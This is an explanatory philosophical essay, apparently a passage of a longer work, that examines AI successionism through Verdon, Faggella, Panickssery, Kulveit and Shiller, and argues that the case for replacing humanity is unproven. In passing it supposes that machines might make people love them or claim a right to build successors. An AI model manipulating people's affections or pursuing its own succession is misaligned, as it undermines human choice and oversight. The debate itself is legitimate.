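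In 2022 Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Beff Jezos, helped start a movement called effective accelerationism. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, the newsletter version of a report by the journalist Sigal Samuel, quotes him as saying that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". He wants us to develop advanced AI as fast as possible because he has faith in the universe's tendency towards more intelligent systems. But even if the universe does tend that way, we would still need a reason to help it along, just as we would need a reason to make stars burn out sooner.

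Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) opens at a symposium that Daniel Faggella organised in New York in September 2025 to discuss a "worthy successor" to humanity. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

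Faggella compared consciousness to a flame, and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have experiences better than any we can imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? Like Singer's image of receptacles, this comparison assumes that only what a being contains matters. But people, unlike torches, have an interest in continuing to exist and mind being replaced. A flame can also pass to a second torch without going out on the first, so the comparison supports humans and AI both carrying the flame just as well as it supports replacing humanity.

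Samuel thinks successionism is becoming highly influential. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, along with staff from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has listed effective accelerationists among his "patron saints". This shows that powerful people are interested in the movement, but not that they want humanity to end. Carson also attended, and someone can admire Verdon's enthusiasm for technology without sharing his indifference to biology.

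### Preferring our own kind

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery opposes replacing humanity with artificial minds because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her own family to strangers with similar qualities. She would not let anyone sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She does not claim that value depends on being made of flesh, and agrees that this would be hard to defend.

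She would still accept very gradual improvement, as long as each generation came from the last one and endorsed the next. She might even accept a computer simulation of her family's future evolution, if it worked perfectly and everyone in it lived as real a life as we do. She adds that every generation along the way would have to live in full, because she values her children for themselves and not only for the grandchildren they may produce. She is unsure whether she would edit her own genes, one at a time, until she became her distant descendant, but thinks she might if she could reflect on and approve each step.

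Shiller would call this a bias. He says that attachment to our own existence leads us to favour our own sex, subculture, race or species over others, and that we should set such biases aside. Similarly, one of Panickssery's readers says he has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to resist it. So the fact that a preference is part of our biology doesn't show that we should act on it.

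Another reader answers that we can drop urges that interfere with our other goals and keep the rest. This only partly helps Panickssery, because her preference may interfere with other goals. The first reader says he also wants more happiness and variety in the world, and would have to give up some of both to keep the world entirely human.

The comparison with racism is the most serious problem for her. Most of us would be disturbed by someone who wanted members of their own race to inherit the Earth. But this wish is so objectionable because people of other races already exist and have an equal claim to live there. If nobody has created the artificial minds yet, choosing to have human children instead wrongs nobody. The comparison would be much stronger once conscious machines existed. A preference for our own kind could then justify looking after human beings first, as parents look after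 their own children first, but it could not justify leaving the machines with nothing.

Panickssery also concedes that her preference gives other people no reason to share it, just as her love for her family gives nobody else a reason to prefer them. Because most people want their descendants to exist, she argues, they can cooperate to protect that future. Persuading someone who doesn't care whether their descendants are human would take a different argument.

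One reader in the same discussion suggests how such a person might decide. Before accepting any successor, he would want to meet it and see whether it gave him the same joy as watching a child play and learn. He thinks we might create beings who inspired more love than humans do because they deserved it more. This test is more appealing than trusting a formula for well-being, but it is risky if the machines are good at making us love them.

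### Consent and the right to continue

If everyone freely accepted Shiller's proposal, it would be hard to say whom it wronged, but many people would not accept it. Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wants AI to succeed us will have to rely mainly on force or trickery, and neither would make the replacement right.

Kulveit allows that a future humanity might decide, after careful thought, to hand over to artificial minds. But he thinks that we are very far from the limits of how wise people can become, individually or together, and that we should work on becoming wiser first. He also accuses successionists of defending only the claim that some kind of succession might one day be good when they are challenged, and then going on as if they had shown that the kind we are likely to get will be good.

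He adds that people alive today have no right to choose extinction for everyone who might live later, or to betray ancestors who struggled and suffered to get us here. These arguments are weaker. Any claim that possible people have on us would, as before, extend to possible machines. And as Paine argued against Burke, the dead can't decide forever what the living may do.

Agreement among most people could also threaten those who disagree. One reader of Panickssery's post thinks most humans might, after reflection, come to see having a child without enhancing it as child abuse, because the child would have a much worse life than it could have had. Shiller's talk of "vicious traits" that we need not pass on could encourage this attitude. In his proposal, only the right to reproductive autonomy protects parents who still want an ordinary child.

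Some opponents of successionism say that people have a right to go on living and having children without first proving that they are the best use of the world's resources. These opponents therefore refuse to argue about whether humans or machines would live better. We already accept this right in ordinary life. The residents of a town don't have to show that it is better than every other town that could stand on the same land, and a couple who want a baby don't have to prove that nobody could have a happier one.

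A right of this kind is a good defence against being forced out, but it doesn't show that we should choose to stay. I may have every right to keep an empty spare house, and giving it away may still be generous. Since Shiller argues only that replacing ourselves would be good and decent, he can accept the right. His opponents need a further reason, such as Panickssery's preference or the value of human ways of living, to show that exercising that right would be good.

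The right needs limits as well. If people may pursue their goals without justifying them, AI developers could claim the same freedom to build a successor, and so could a powerful machine. The obvious limit is that nobody may take away another's equal right to continue. That would forbid developers from imposing a successor on the rest of us. If conscious machines ever existed, it would also forbid us from destroying them just because we were here first.

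### Why the view appeals to people who build AI

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit mainly tries to explain why the view spreads. He says ideas often catch on because they relieve an uncomfortable conflict between things we already believe, and that people who develop AI have several such conflicts. Most know the arguments that AI could be dangerous, yet they are helping to make it more powerful and want to think of themselves as good. They may also be sad that machines will outdo them at work they love, or dread a catastrophe. Many have learned from the last few centuries that technology makes life better, and would like to be on the winning side of history.

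Successionism relieves all of this at once. If AI is our rightful heir, the people who build it are heroes, and the end of humanity is part of a story that turns out well. Kulveit expects such ideas to draw on whatever makes that story easier to believe, such as guilt about what humans have done to the environment or the memory of earlier campaigns against prejudice. He hopes that people who know about this pressure will be more suspicious of any answer that makes them the hero.

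He believes successionism is both false and dangerous, but he makes clear that the main part of his essay does not try to show that it is false. This limit matters because explaining why people find a belief attractive doesn't tell us whether it is true. For example, a man's fear of flying might make him eager to believe that planes are safer than cars, and planes are in fact safer.

Such an explanation can still be useful. If AI developers would be drawn to successionism whether or not it was true, the number of developers who believe it is no evidence in its favour. That is a good answer to anyone impressed by the guest list at Faggella's symposium, but not to Shiller, who gives premises that we can examine for ourselves. Likewise, Shiller's claim that his critics are biased towards their own species may explain why many people recoil from his conclusion, but they could still be right to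 reject it.

In the discussion of *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the essay escalates a kind of warfare between people who worry about AI and people who want to speed it up. He thought it bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and said that someone could write a very similar essay about the appeal of AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about the ideas of people who expect AI to cause a disaster, and that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken almost any ideology. If he is right, such an explanation can weaken true beliefs as well as false ones, so we still have to check whether Shiller's premises hold.
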